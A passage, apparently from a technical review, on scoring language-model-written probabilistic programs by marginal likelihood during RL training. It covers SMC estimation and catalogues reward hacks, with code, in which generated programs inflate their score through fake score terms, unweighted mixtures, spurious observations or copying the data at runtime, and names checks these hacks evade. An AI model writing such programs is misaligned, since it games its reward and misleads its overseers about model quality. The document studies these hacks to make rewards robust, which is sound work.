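| Fixed at 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Beta(100, 1) | −0.03 | −2.67 | −0.94 |
| Beta(4, 1) | −0.56 | −1.47 | −0.52 |
| Uniform | −1.39 | −1.83 | −0.50 |

The most extreme prior scores highest on the same flips the author saw, but the best choice for new flips is Beta(4, 1), the posterior that someone with a uniform prior would reach after seeing three heads. Having seen data can still improve the author's score, but only if the author learns the right amount from them.

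### Noise and repeated use

Scores on unseen data are fair but noisy. In the coin task, the uniform-prior model leads the fair coin by 0.14 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55, because it scores lower than the fair coin on every mixed sequence. The average lead reaches twice its standard error after about 58 independent sets of flips, or about twelve training steps at the five prompts per step used in the coin runs.

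Simulated tasks can supply as many new datasets as we like, but real datasets are limited. If we hold out half of a dataset for scoring, we average over half as many points, which raises the standard error by about 40%. The author also has fewer points to learn from when deciding what kind of model to write.

Scoring every program on the same held-out set saves data, but the rewards gradually reveal the set. Suppose 160 programs each hard-code a random guess at three hidden flips. About 20 will be right, and GRPO will reinforce those. If the same flips are used again at the next step, the language model can learn them without having read them. Using fresh data for each prompt prevents this, because the right guess changes every time, but it doesn't prevent copying if the prompt includes the values on which the program will be scored.

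Blind guessing should score badly on fresh data, because a wrong guess gives the data probability zero and earns a reward of −∞. But training code can't use an infinite reward, so wrong guesses need separate handling. Karwowski and colleagues gave programs that failed to run an advantage of zero, which left them out of the update. If a training system treated wrong guesses the same way, guessing would carry no risk, since right guesses would be reinforced and wrong ones ignored. The alternative is to give zero-probability programs a very low finite reward. In the coin task, the best guesses are three heads and three tails, each of which is right a quarter of the time, so any reward below about −2.6 nats for a wrong guess makes guessing worse on average than using the uniform prior.

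Reusing the same data also distorts the choice of a final program. Giordano describes a researcher who measures many quantities and reports the largest estimate as though it had been chosen in advance. Picking the highest-scoring program overstates its quality in the same way. The first coin run generated 23,053 programs. If that many equally good programs had independent, normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest score would be too high by about four standard deviations of that error. The final comparison therefore needs data that was not used in training or selection.

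*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests added little to a language model judge in detecting cheating by coding agents. The agents were given programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers to visible test cases, and they did not know that some tests had been held out. The judge detected the unambiguous cases very well. But the study used held-out tests to detect cheating after it had happened. When the reward itself is computed on held-out data, copying the visible answers brings no reward, so nobody has to detect it.

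### The predictive form

Another option is to let the program learn from the training data and reward it only for predicting a new point:

log Z(train + new point) − log Z(train)

This is the log-probability of the new point given the training data. If a program memorises the training data, both terms rise by the same amount, so the reward doesn't change. The author can therefore see the training data, as long as the new point stays hidden. Some terms added to the score cancel in the same way, but others don't. The reward also discourages using the training data twice, as the last column of the table shows. An author who builds the three heads into a Beta(4, 1) prior scores slightly lower than one who keeps the uniform prior, because the program then learns from the same heads again.

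Karwowski and colleagues used this form in a second experiment, in which a language model wrote one-variable regressions in Stan. Each program learned from eight training points and predicted eight test points. The researchers added each test point to the training data separately and averaged the eight results. The prompts they published name the data variables but give no values, so the language model could not copy them. This experiment was therefore much closer to their formal protocol than the coin runs.

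Scoring the points one at a time also makes normalisation easier to check, because the evaluator can integrate over one new value instead of eight. The drawback is that the scores are noisy. Even when a model has the right line and the right amount of scatter, its score for one normally distributed measurement has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats. Averaging over eight points reduces this to 0.25, and halving that would take 32 points. Karwowski and colleagues chose eight as a compromise between noise and the time needed for numerical integration. Programs scored on the same points share much of this noise, so comparisons within a GRPO group are more reliable than these standard deviations suggest.

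The predictive form reduces the penalty for a wide prior, but it also reduces the penalty for needless flexibility, as the conditional scores of Lotfi and colleagues did. Neither form helps if the model's author has seen the new points, because placing a spike of probability at a memorised test value raises the predictive score as much as it raises the full marginal likelihood.

### Charging for the program itself

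If the author must see the scoring data, we can instead penalize the program for the information it contains. A full Bayesian treatment does this with a prior over programs, fixed before the data arrive. For three coin flips, there are eight possible sequences and so eight programs that each hard-code a different one. If these programs share the prior equally, each has prior probability 1/8, and the one that matches the data scores log 1/8 + log 1, or −2.08 nats. The fair-coin model gets the same score, so copying the data into the program gives no advantage.

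The same calculation removes the gain from density spikes. Specifying a memorised value to one more decimal digit allows a spike ten times narrower, which raises the log density by 2.3 nats. But if the prior spreads its probability evenly over the ten possible digits, specifying one of them lowers the log prior probability by log 10, which is also 2.3 nats.

A penalty on program length approximates such a prior if it grows in proportion to the amount of memorised data. The logarithmic penalty in *Stochastic Summaries* grows much more slowly. Extending a program from 100 nodes to 150 lowers its score by 0.41 nats, but if the extra 50 nodes hard-code 50 flips of a fair coin, they raise the score by 34.7 nats. A steeper penalty would prevent this, but it would also penalise useful detail in programs that don't memorise data, and someone would have to choose its strength.

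The usual GRPO penalty for drifting away from a reference model can also serve as a prior over programs. Suppose that training maximises the average of log Z(y) minus the KL divergence from the reference model's distribution over programs. The best policy then writes each program with probability proportional to

(reference model's probability of the program) × Z(y)

This is Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior. It requires a penalty weight of 1, since a weight of 0.1 would raise Z(y) to the tenth power and make the reward for copying far larger. The reference model's prompt must also exclude the data. If the prompt contains the flips, the model may already assign quite a high probability to a program that copies them.

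None of these penalties stops a program from reading the answer when it runs. If we replace the list `[1, 1, 0]` in the memorised program with `data["y"]`, the code no longer needs to contain the flips, so its length stays the same however many there are. The program reports probability 1 for whatever sequence it receives, so it gets the maximum score on held-out data too. A normalisation test can catch it, because it gives probability 1 to each of the eight possible sequences, for a total data mass of 8 instead of 1.

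## Estimating the marginal likelihood with sequential Monte Carlo

The coin examples used exact formulas for log Z. A training loop can't rely on having an exact formula, because the language model may write a program with any number of unknowns, related in any way. The inference engine therefore estimates Z(y) by random sampling. Karwowski and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) with 500 particles, which are random settings of the parameters that move from the prior to the posterior in stages.

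### Why a plain average fails

Z(y) is the average likelihood over the prior, so the obvious way to estimate it is to draw N values of θ from the prior and average p(y|θ). This works well for the coin with a uniform prior. With 500 draws, the standard error for the sequence heads, heads, tails is 2.7% of Z, or 0.027 nats in log Z.

Now suppose a model has ten unknown means, each with a standard normal prior. We have 100 measurements of each, with standard deviation 1, and each set averages zero. The posterior for each mean then has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Only one prior draw in 100 million has all ten means within 0.2 of zero, and such draws contribute most of the integral. We would need about 340 million draws just to reduce the standard error to the size of Z.

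Most runs include no good draws and give an estimate that is too low, while a very few include one and give an estimate that is far too high. With 500 draws from this model, the estimate of log Z is typically about 60 nats too low.

### Raising the exponent in steps

SMC avoids the long jump from prior to posterior by inserting distributions between them. Write ℓ(θ) for log p(y|θ). PyMC's *Sequential Monte Carlo* (2021) defines a tempered posterior, in which an exponent β controls how much the likelihood counts:

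p_β(θ) ∝ p(y|θ)^β p(θ)

At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the posterior. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw N particles from the prior and set β to 0.
2. Raise β to a new value, by an amount small enough that many particles still fit reasonably well.
3. Give each particle the weight exp((β_new − β_old) ℓ), and record the average weight.
4. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Good particles get copied and bad ones disappear.
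5. Move each particle with a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes random changes that leave the current tempered posterior unchanged. This separates the copies.
6. Repeat from step 2 until β reaches 1.

The recorded averages give the marginal likelihood. Let Z_β be the integral of p(y|θ)^β p(θ), so that Z₀ = 1 and Z₁ = Z(y). Splitting the exponent in two gives

Z_new = ∫ exp((β_new − β_old) ℓ(θ)) · p(y|θ)^β_old p(θ) dθ

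The second factor is Z_old times the old tempered posterior. The ratio Z_new/Z_old is therefore the average weight under that posterior, which is what the particles estimate in step 3. Multiplying all the ratios leaves Z₁/Z₀ = Z(y), and taking logarithms gives

log Ẑ = Σ_t log[(1/N) Σ_i exp((β_t − β_{t−1}) ℓ_i)]

where ℓ_i is the log-likelihood of particle i at the start of step t.

With four particles, the calculation is small enough to follow by hand. For three heads and a uniform prior, the log-likelihood is ℓ = 3 log θ. If β goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, a particle at θ gets weight θ^1.5 at each step.

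| Change in β | Particles | Weights | Average | Log of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.21, 0.46, 0.78 | 0.372 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.46, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.567 | −0.57 |

Between the rows, resampling dropped the particle at 0.10 and copied the one at 0.85, and the moves then shifted three of the four particles. The estimate is −0.99 − 0.57 = −1.56 nats, and the exact value is log(1/4), or −1.39. With unlimited particles, the two averages would be 0.4 and 0.625, whose product is 1/4.

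In practice the algorithm picks the values of β as it runs, usually based on the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. Karamanis and Seljak (2024), in *Persistent Sampling*, describe the standard rule, which raises β as far as possible while keeping the effective sample size above a chosen fraction of N. *SMC samplers*, a tutorial for the Python library particles, fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation to 30 measurements. With the fraction at one half, β went through 0.0008, 0.011, 0.062, 0.227 and 0.788 before reaching 1. With the fraction at one tenth, the only intermediate values were 0.037 and 0.79, but fewer particles contributed usefully to each average.

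For the ten-means model, the one-half rule takes 11 steps. With 500 particles, log Ẑ has a standard error of about 0.14 nats if the moves spread the particles out properly. A plain average would need about 17 billion draws to reach the same standard error.

### The calculation in PyMC

The SMC code in PyMC (2024) computes the formula in two lines:

```python
log_weights_un = (new_beta - old_beta) * self.likelihood_logp
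self.log_marginal_likelihood += logsumexp(log_weights_un) - np.log(self.draws)
```

`likelihood_logp` holds the ℓ of each particle (PyMC includes any score terms in it), `draws` is N, and `logsumexp` sums the exponentials and takes the logarithm. The running total starts at zero. By default, PyMC uses 2,000 particles and keeps the effective sample size at half of N. One of its two move methods fits a normal distribution to the particles and proposes new positions from it. It repeats the proposals until further moves barely reduce the correlation with the starting positions.

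The current release of PyMC is 6.4.0, from November 2026. The release notes for PyMC 6.0, which changed the default backend and the preferred sampler, list no change to SMC. An auditor should still look up these two lines in the installed version, because they define the reward.

The coin task needs little tempering. For the uniform-prior program and a mixed sequence, the effective sample size at β = 1 is 73% of N, so the code goes directly to β = 1 and the estimate is a plain average over prior draws. For three heads, it uses one intermediate step, near β = 0.8. With 500 particles, the standard errors are about 0.03 nats on mixed sequences and 0.05 on three heads or three tails. If we estimate all eight marginal likelihoods separately and sum them, the total data mass has a standard error of about 0.017. Karwowski and colleagues flagged a program when the logarithm of its mass was more than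 0.05 from zero, so their tolerance was about three standard errors for this program.

### Right on average, but low in logarithms

If we fix the values of β and the moves in advance, Ẑ is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is exactly Z. This isn't obvious, because each population of particles depends on the one before. Consider two steps with weights w₁ and w₂. Resampling picks particle i with probability w₁(θᵢ)/Σⱼ w₁(θⱼ), so the expected second average is

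Σᵢ w₁(θᵢ) h(θᵢ) / Σⱼ w₁(θⱼ)

where h(θ) is the expected value of w₂ after a move that starts from θ. Multiplying by the first average, (1/N) Σⱼ w₁(θⱼ), cancels the denominator and leaves (1/N) Σᵢ w₁(θᵢ) h(θᵢ). Averaged over draws from the prior, this is Z_β₁ times the mean of h under the first tempered posterior. The move leaves that posterior unchanged, so the mean of h is just the mean of w₂, which is Z/Z_β₁, and the product is Z. The same cancellation works for any number of steps. It doesn't require the moves to explore well. Poor moves make the estimate noisier, but they don't shift its average.

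The reward, however, is log Ẑ, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. If Ẑ is equally likely to be 0.5Z or 1.5Z, its average is Z, but the errors in log Ẑ are −0.69 and +0.41 nats, which average −0.14. When log Ẑ is roughly normal with variance v, the average shortfall is about v/2, which is 0.001 nats for three heads with 500 particles and 0.01 nats for the ten-means model.

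Unbiasedness also makes large overestimates unlikely. Since Ẑ is never negative and has mean Z, the probability that log Ẑ exceeds log Z by more than a nats is at most e^(−a). There is no such bound for underestimates, as the plain average's 60-nat error showed.

PyMC doesn't fix its schedule in advance, though. It sets β and the proposals using the same particles it then weights, so the proof of unbiasedness doesn't apply. Karamanis and Seljak say the bias from adapting β is often negligible and the estimates still converge as N grows. They also warn that the effective sample size is sometimes an unreliable guide. Anyone who needs an exactly unbiased estimate can run SMC once to choose the schedule and proposals, freeze them, and run it again with fresh particles.

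### What the noise does to a reward

Reinforcement learning with a mean-centred advantage responds to a program's average reward, so noise in estimating a program's marginal likelihood lowers the incentive to write it. A program with v = 1 loses half a nat, over three times the average difference between the uniform-prior and fair-coin models. This is safer than rewarding noisy programs, but it still distorts the reward in favour of models that are easy to integrate. A language model could learn to avoid posteriors with several peaks or many parameters even where the data support them. Doubling the number of particles roughly halves the penalty.

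Selecting the program with the highest score has the opposite effect. Suppose that a search scores 1,000 equally good programs, with an estimation error of 0.5 nats on each. The highest score will be about 1.5 nats too high, and the search will have chosen its program by luck. Programs with noisier estimates are more likely to be selected. Running SMC again on the leading programs, with new random numbers, gives scores that the selection hasn't inflated. This takes only more computing time, unlike correcting for luck in the data, which requires new data.

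Leaving failed runs out of the update, as Karwowski and colleagues did, can also let a program benefit from noise in the estimate. If the program fails mostly on random draws that would have given a low estimate, the estimates from the surviving runs are too high. Because Ẑ averages Z over all runs, the surviving runs can average at most Z divided by the survival rate. A program that survives one run in ten could therefore gain up to log 10, or 2.3 nats. Giving failed runs a low finite reward is safer, as it is for wrong guesses at hidden flips.

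### Why harmonic means are worse

Some estimators err in the direction that training rewards. The best known is the harmonic mean, which is tempting because it needs only posterior samples, and most inference software produces those anyway. It rests on an identity:

∫ [1/p(y|θ)] p(θ|y) dθ = 1/Z(y)

We can therefore estimate Z by averaging 1/p(y|θ) over posterior samples and inverting the result. The average is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is too low on average, which makes log Ẑ too high on average. This bias inflates the expected reward more for programs whose marginal likelihood is harder to estimate.

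The noise can also be extreme. For three heads and a uniform prior, the posterior density is 4θ³ and the quantity to average is θ⁻³. Its mean is 4, the correct value, but its variance is infinite because rare small values of θ contribute enormous terms. The typical error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

The harmonic mean also tends to miss the penalty for a vague prior. In the earlier example with 20 measurements, the widest prior lowered the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 nats but left the posterior almost unchanged. A harmonic-mean estimate uses only posterior samples and their likelihoods, so in practice it would hardly change.

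### Other estimators

Exact formulas for the marginal likelihood are best where they exist, as they do for a coin with a beta prior on its bias or normal data with a normal prior on the mean. If a program's unknowns are all discrete, the marginal likelihood can also be computed exactly by summing over every combination of their values, provided there aren't too many. But recognising these cases automatically in arbitrary code would take substantial separate work.

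Quadrature works well with one or two continuous unknowns. It evaluates the likelihood times the prior on a grid and adds up the results. In their regression experiment, Karwowski and colleagues fixed the program's interface to a single unknown slope and integrated over equally spaced values of it. The number of evaluations rises steeply with the number of unknowns, and a grid with 100 points in each of ten dimensions needs 10²⁰ of them.

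Quadrature has no random noise, but a program can exploit its grid. Suppose the points are 0.1 apart and a program gives the slope a normal prior centred on one of them, with standard deviation 0.001. The prior is valid, but only its peak falls on a grid point, and quadrature treats that peak as 0.1 wide. This overestimates the prior's total mass by a factor of 40, or 3.7 nats. A reward equal to the full log Z would include those 3.7 nats. In the predictive form that Karwowski and colleagues used, the error appears in both terms and cancels.

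Bridge sampling combines posterior samples with samples from a distribution g that we can draw from and evaluate, such as a normal distribution fitted to the posterior. For any suitable function h,

Z = (average over g of h(θ) p(y|θ) p(θ)/g(θ)) / (average over the posterior of h(θ))

A good choice of h gives little weight to regions where only one of the two distributions has samples, which avoids the enormous terms that appear in the harmonic mean. The estimate is accurate when g resembles the posterior. If the posterior samples miss a peak, the estimate is wrong, with no obvious sign of the error.

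Nested sampling starts with N points from the prior. It repeatedly removes the point with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new draw from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher. Each removal shrinks the remaining prior mass by a factor of about e^(−1/N), so we can compute Ẑ by summing each removed point's likelihood times the prior mass removed with it. The error in log Ẑ is about √(H/N), where H is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior. For the ten-means model with 500 points, this gives 0.19 nats, comparable to SMC. The difficult part is drawing from the restricted prior. According to the documentation of PyAutoFit, a model-fitting library, summing SMC's increments gives log Z on the same scale as a nested sampler's, so we can check one method against the other.

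Persistent sampling, which Karamanis and Seljak introduced, is a variant of SMC that keeps the particles from every earlier step. It treats them all as draws from a mixture of the tempered distributions. *Persistent Sampling As An Extension To Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) gives the unnormalised weight of an old particle at step t as

p(y|θ)^β_t / [(1/(t−1)) Σ_{s<t} p(y|θ)^β_s / Ẑ_s]

Averaging these weights over all (t − 1)N particles gives Ẑ_t. The old likelihoods are already in memory, so the extra weights require no new likelihood evaluations, and Karamanis and Seljak report that the estimates of Z have significantly lower variance than with standard SMC. However, the earlier estimates Ẑ_s now appear in a denominator, so the cancellation that makes SMC unbiased no longer applies. BlackJAX, a library of samplers, includes an implementation.

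Another variant, waste-free SMC, keeps the intermediate MCMC positions that standard SMC throws away. The particles library uses it by default and can estimate the variance of log Ẑ from a single run. A training system could use this estimate to give more particles to programs with noisy scores.

### Bounds from both sides

A low variance between runs doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate, since every run may miss the same peak. Roger Grosse, Zoubin Ghahramani and Ryan Adams proposed a stronger test in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015). Ordinary tempering from the prior to the posterior gives a log Ẑ that is too low on average. They also run the process backwards, starting from an exact posterior draw and lowering β from 1 to 0. Each step now has the weight exp(−(β_t − β_{t−1}) ℓ), and the product of the weights along the path is an unbiased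 estimate of 1/Z. Inverting it gives a log Ẑ that is too high on average. (The harmonic mean is the special case with only one step.)

If forward runs average −52.3 nats and backward runs average −51.9, then, apart from sampling noise, the true value lies between them and neither average is off by more than 0.4 nats. A wide gap means that at least one of the averages is inaccurate.

The backward run needs an exact posterior draw, which we normally lack but can get by simulating the data. If we draw θ from the prior and then y from p(y|θ), the pair has joint probability p(θ) p(y|θ), which equals Z(y) p(θ|y). The θ that generated y is therefore also an exact draw from the posterior given y. Each simulated dataset supplies only one such draw, but one is enough to start the backward run.

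So the method can't give upper and lower bounds on a program's score on real data, and a dataset simulated from one program can't provide the starting point for another. An evaluator can still use the method for calibration by simulating data of the right size from each type of program and measuring the gap between the bounds. The method also assumes that the program generates data from the same model that it scores. Score terms break that assumption because forward simulation ignores them.

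### Constants that Stan leaves out

An estimator can accurately estimate the wrong quantity if the log-probability it uses is missing constant terms. Most MCMC methods need the log-probability only up to a constant, so by default Stan saves time by dropping terms that don't depend on any parameter. Karwowski and colleagues had to set the option `log_prob_propto=0` to keep these terms.

For a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a fixed number σ, the log density of a measurement is

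−log σ − 0.92 − (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

If μ depends on a parameter, the default keeps only the last term. We might hope that the loss shifts every program's reward equally, which wouldn't matter in a GRPO group, but −log σ differs between programs. In the regression experiment the true noise had a standard deviation of 2.3, and the only parameter allowed was the slope. The expected log density per point, with the slope known, is:

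| Fixed σ in the program | All terms kept (nats) | Constants dropped (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | −2.25 | −0.50 |
| 1000 | −7.83 | 0.00 |

With the constants dropped, the best program is the one that predicts nothing, and it needs no score term or unusual code. The predictive form doesn't fix this, because it cancels the constants of the training points but still leaves out the constant of the new point.

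### Overflow and rounding

The normalisation guarantee for Karwowski and colleagues' safe language assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. The researchers say they do not address numerical failures such as overflow.

In the usual 64-bit format, the exponential of anything above about 709.8 is too large to store. Log-sum-exp avoids this by subtracting the largest term before exponentiating and adding it back at the end, but this doesn't work when a log-likelihood is infinite. In PyMC's code, a value of +∞ on a single particle, or −∞ on every particle, makes the effective sample size undefined, and the run stops with an error. A wrong guess at the flips can therefore lead to a failed run with no penalty instead of a very low reward.

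Rounding causes errors that are harder to notice. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around one million are 0.06 apart, so storing a score of that size can shift it by up to 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the average difference between the two coin models. PyAutoFit's SMC sampler runs only in 64-bit arithmetic, but even 64 bits aren't enough if a program can make its score arbitrarily large. Suppose that log Z is −17 for the training data and −20 with a new point added, for a predictive reward of −3. Adding 10¹⁷ to both should leave the reward unchanged. But 64-bit numbers of that size are 16 apart, so both round to 10¹⁷ − 16 and the reward becomes 0. Rejecting any score beyond, say, a billion nats would prevent this.

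### Has a trained model exploited the estimator?

Karwowski and colleagues report no program that earned its reward through estimator error. The exploits they catalogue change the quantity being estimated. We can confirm this for the coin runs, because a genuine model of coin flips never has a likelihood above 1. Every SMC weight is therefore at most 1, as is every average of weights, so log Ẑ can't be positive whichever particles are sampled. Karwowski and colleagues audited 108 programs with positive rewards from the two main runs. They found evidence of a false total mass in 86 and could not resolve the other 22 numerically. By the same argument, each of those 22 must have reported a log-likelihood above zero for some particle, barring an arithmetic fault.

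In the regression experiment, the two kinds of error occurred together. In one program, the language model wrote a false model that added the squares of its prediction errors to its score, which makes the integral over the slope infinite. The reported reward of 1,841.57 nats was finite only because the quadrature stopped at fixed bounds, so the grid determined the size of the reward.

Karwowski and colleagues leave attacks on the inference algorithm to future work, and expect them to be possible in models that need approximate inference, such as those built on simulators. Their coin runs are weak evidence about such models, because with 500 particles the estimate for a simple coin program is off by only a few hundredths of a nat, while a score term could add the full +20.

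## How a program can raise its reward without fitting the data better

SMC estimates whatever integral a program defines. If a program adds 5 nats to its own log-likelihood, the particles still approximate the posterior and repeated runs still agree, but the estimate is 5 nats above the log marginal likelihood of the underlying model. Using more particles doesn't remove the excess, because it is part of the integral that SMC is estimating.

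### Total data mass and likelihood hacking

A probabilistic program has two kinds of input. It models some of them, such as coin flips or the responses in a regression, and takes others as given, such as covariates or the number of flips. Write y for the modelled data and x for everything taken as given. The total data mass is

M(x) = Σ Z(y; x), summed over every y that could have occurred

For continuous data, an integral over y replaces the sum. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as M(x) ≠ 1 for at least one x. A single such x is enough because training could steer the language model towards it. For example, a regression program might add 10 nats to its log-likelihood only when a covariate exceeds 100. Its mass M(x) would then be about 22,000 on datasets with such a covariate and 1 on all others.

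The definition depends only on the program, not on the data that occurred, the size of the reward or anyone's purpose. A program qualifies whether its mass is below 1 or above it. The Stan program with half a normal distribution, which Domke noticed, is therefore a likelihood hack, even though it loses 0.69 nats. The memorised-flips program is not a likelihood hack, because its eight values sum to 1.

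When M is finite, log M is the part of the reward that does not depend on how well the program describes the data. In a language with score terms, log M has no upper limit.

### How a score term reaches the reward in PyMC

PyMC's SMC code takes two quantities from the model. It uses `model.varlogp` as the log prior and `model.datalogp` as the log-likelihood. PyMC's documentation defines `datalogp` as the log-probability of the observed variables plus the potential terms, so everything in a `pm.Potential` goes into the likelihood. If s(θ, y) is the sum of those terms, the code estimates

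Z(y) = ∫ exp(s(θ, y)) p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ

If s is a constant c, each tempering step multiplies every particle's weight by the same extra factor, exp((β_new − β_old) c). The logarithm of the average weight therefore rises by (β_new − β_old) c. The steps in β add up to 1, so the final estimate of the log marginal likelihood rises by exactly c, whatever the schedule.

In the earlier example with four particles and three heads, the two average weights were 0.372 and 0.567, and log Ẑ was −1.56. With c = 5, both averages grow by a factor of e^2.5, to 4.53 and 6.91. Their logarithms, 1.51 and 1.93, add up to 3.44, so log Ẑ rises by 5 nats.

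Nothing else in the run changes. The relative weights are the same, so the effective sample size, the values of β and the resampling are also unchanged. The constant also cancels in each MCMC comparison of a new position with the old one. With the same random seed and exact arithmetic, the two programs would end with identical particles, so posterior plots and convergence diagnostics would not differ between them.

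Forward simulation doesn't reveal the extra score term either, because it draws a bias from the prior, then draws flips with that bias, and never evaluates the term. A simulation of the uniform-prior coin gives three heads a quarter of the time with or without the extra 5 nats, while the reported marginal likelihood rises from 0.25 to 37. PyMC has a warning about this that begins "The effect of Potentials", but the SMC code suppresses it when drawing the first particles from the prior. That is reasonable, since the weights bring the terms back in afterwards, but it means this step leaves no warning in a training log.

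### Adding a constant

The rows below all start from the uniform-prior coin and make one change.

| Change | M | log Z, three heads (nats) | log Z, a mixed sequence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1.39 | −2.48 |
| Add a constant 9.21 | 10,001 | 7.82 | 6.73 |
| Add −log θ − log(1−θ), kept finite by 10⁻⁶ | 27.6 | 2.51 | −0.69 |
| Add two copies of each flip's distribution | 8 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
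| Set each flip's bias to the flip itself | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the bias to the observed share of heads | 2.89 | 0 | −1.91 |
| Observe the flips twice | 0.34 | −1.95 | −4.65 |

The constant comes from a program in Karwowski and colleagues' catalogue of exploits. Its score term was −log(10⁻⁴) − log(1 − 10⁻⁴), which looks like part of a probability calculation but contains no data or parameters. The term multiplies Z by about 10,000 for all eight sequences. The program's reward was 8.39 nats, so the rest of the program contributed −0.82 nats.

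A program can also add a constant without any score term, by observing something that isn't data:

```python
pm.Normal("extra", mu=0, sigma=1e-6, observed=0)
```

The density of this narrow Gaussian at its centre is about 399,000, so the line adds 12.9 nats to every reward. Because the line uses only an ordinary distribution and an ordinary observation, it would pass both a check for `pm.Potential` and a check that every distribution in the program is proper.

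### Terms that depend on hidden parameters

Most of the score terms in the catalogue vary with the coin's bias. When a term depends on θ but not on y, its effect on the total mass is easy to calculate. For any fixed θ, the likelihoods of the eight sequences sum to 1, so only the prior average of the extra factor remains:

M = average of exp(s(θ)) over the prior

The effect on the reward for one dataset is a different average:

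Z with the term / Z without it = average of exp(s(θ)) over the posterior given y

The third row of the table shows both. Its term, −log θ − log(1−θ), is never less than log 4, or 1.39 nats, and grows without limit as the bias approaches 0 or 1. The generated code adds 10⁻⁶ inside each logarithm, keeping the term below about 14 nats. A mixed sequence gains 1.79 nats, while three heads gain 3.90 because their posterior extends to biases near 1, where the term is largest. Karwowski and colleagues found this pattern in three programs, one with a reward of 11.08 nats, across their two main runs.

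A score term can also average to zero and still inflate the mass. One program contained two independent estimates of the bias and added the difference between their logarithms to its score. Suppose that both log-odds have a normal prior with standard deviation 2. The term is then symmetric around zero, so its prior average is zero. But the total mass depends on the average of the term's exponential, which is 4.2 because positive values count for more than negative ones. Karwowski and colleagues report that the term is close to zero when evaluated at a single posterior draw, although the program's reward was 9.83 nats, so detecting the inflation requires the full integral.

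The score term in another program has a more reassuring name. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```python
log_odds = pm.Normal("log_odds", mu=0, sigma=2)
bias = pm.math.sigmoid(log_odds)
pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=bias, observed=data["y"])
distance = pm.math.abs(bias - 0.5)
pm.Potential("regularisation", -10 * pm.math.log(distance + 1e-6))
```

Like ordinary regularisation, this term discourages extreme parameter values, but it does so by adding up to 138 nats when the bias is near one half. A normalised prior could favour those values only by taking probability from others. The exact integral gives a log Z of about 120 nats for each of the eight sequences. These values are practically equal because the posterior puts the bias within a few millionths of one half whatever the flips were. Dividing by M therefore leaves the fair-coin model, which earns −2.08 nats when written without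 the added term.

The name is weak evidence about intent. Human programmers use score terms for regularisation, so a language model trained on their code could easily produce the name by association. The reward doesn't depend on the name, so GRPO reinforces the name along with the term whenever the program scores well.

Other terms in the catalogue give absurd posteriors as well as absurd rewards. For example, "bias_prior" adds −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶), which is 6.9 nats for a fair coin and 69 nats when p is 0.001. If we add this term to the uniform-prior coin and observe three heads, the exact log Z is 77 nats, and the posterior mean for the chance of heads is less than one in a million. The score added when p is near zero outweighs the three heads, which almost rule out a p that small.

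The catalogue has ten patterns, and eight of them are:

| Term added to the score | Reward (nats) |
|---|---|
| −log(10⁻⁴) − log(1 − 10⁻⁴) | 8.39 |
| log(1 + exp(−10 × log-odds)) | 20 (the cap) |
| +10 if p is near 0.5, otherwise −1000 | 5.36 |
| −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶) | 20 (the cap) |
| log(10⁻⁶ + (p + 10⁻⁶)⁻²) | 7.62 |
| −log(p + 10⁻⁶) − log(1 − p + 10⁻⁶) | 11.08 |
| log of one estimate of p minus log of another | 9.83 |
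| log(number of flips + 1) | −0.51 |

The third term makes every bias away from one half practically impossible, but it adds 10 nats near one half, which more than makes up for the lost prior probability. A reward of 5.36 nats implies that about 8% of the prior lay in the favoured region and that the total mass is around 1,700.

The last term adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, so M is 4. The program's reward is still negative because the rest of the reward contributes −1.90 nats. A negative reward therefore doesn't prove that a program is normalised.

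### Adding densities instead of mixing them

In a mixture model, each data point comes from one of several distributions, chosen with probabilities that add up to 1. If a flip comes from a coin with bias 0.9 or one with bias 0.2, each with probability one half, the chance of heads is 0.55 and the chance of tails is 0.45. Without the halves, these values become 1.1 and 0.9, which sum to 2.

This error doubles the value of every flip, so three flips have M = 8. The two distributions can be identical. Karwowski and colleagues add a Gaussian to an identical copy of itself, which leaves the posterior unchanged but gains log 2, or 0.69 nats, per data point. The gain is 69 nats for 100 data points, and summing ten copies instead of two would raise it to 230 nats.

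A human could make the same mistake. In Stan, programmers write mixtures with `target +=`. The function `log_mix` includes the weights, but someone who uses `log_sum_exp` instead has to add the logarithm of each weight by hand. If they forget and the weights should have been equal, the posterior for the other parameters is still correct, so the error may go unnoticed until somebody uses the marginal likelihood.

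### Using the data before observing them

Another generated program, again with renamed variables, earns its reward with no score term:

```python
a = pm.HalfNormal("a", sigma=2, shape=3)
b = pm.HalfNormal("b", sigma=2, shape=3)
log_odds = pm.math.logit(data["y"]) / (a + b)
pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=pm.math.invlogit(log_odds), observed=data["y"])
```

This code sets the bias of each flip to the observed flip itself, which is the runtime copying described earlier. `data["y"]` contains only zeros and ones, whose log-odds are minus and plus infinity. Dividing either infinity by a positive number leaves it unchanged, and converting back gives 0 or 1 again. So `a` and `b` have no effect, even though the code looks like a model with two unknown quantities per flip. Every sequence gets probability 1, so M is 8 and the reward is exactly 0 nats. Forward simulation with the same inputs would reproduce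 the observed flips every time, which might look like an excellent fit.

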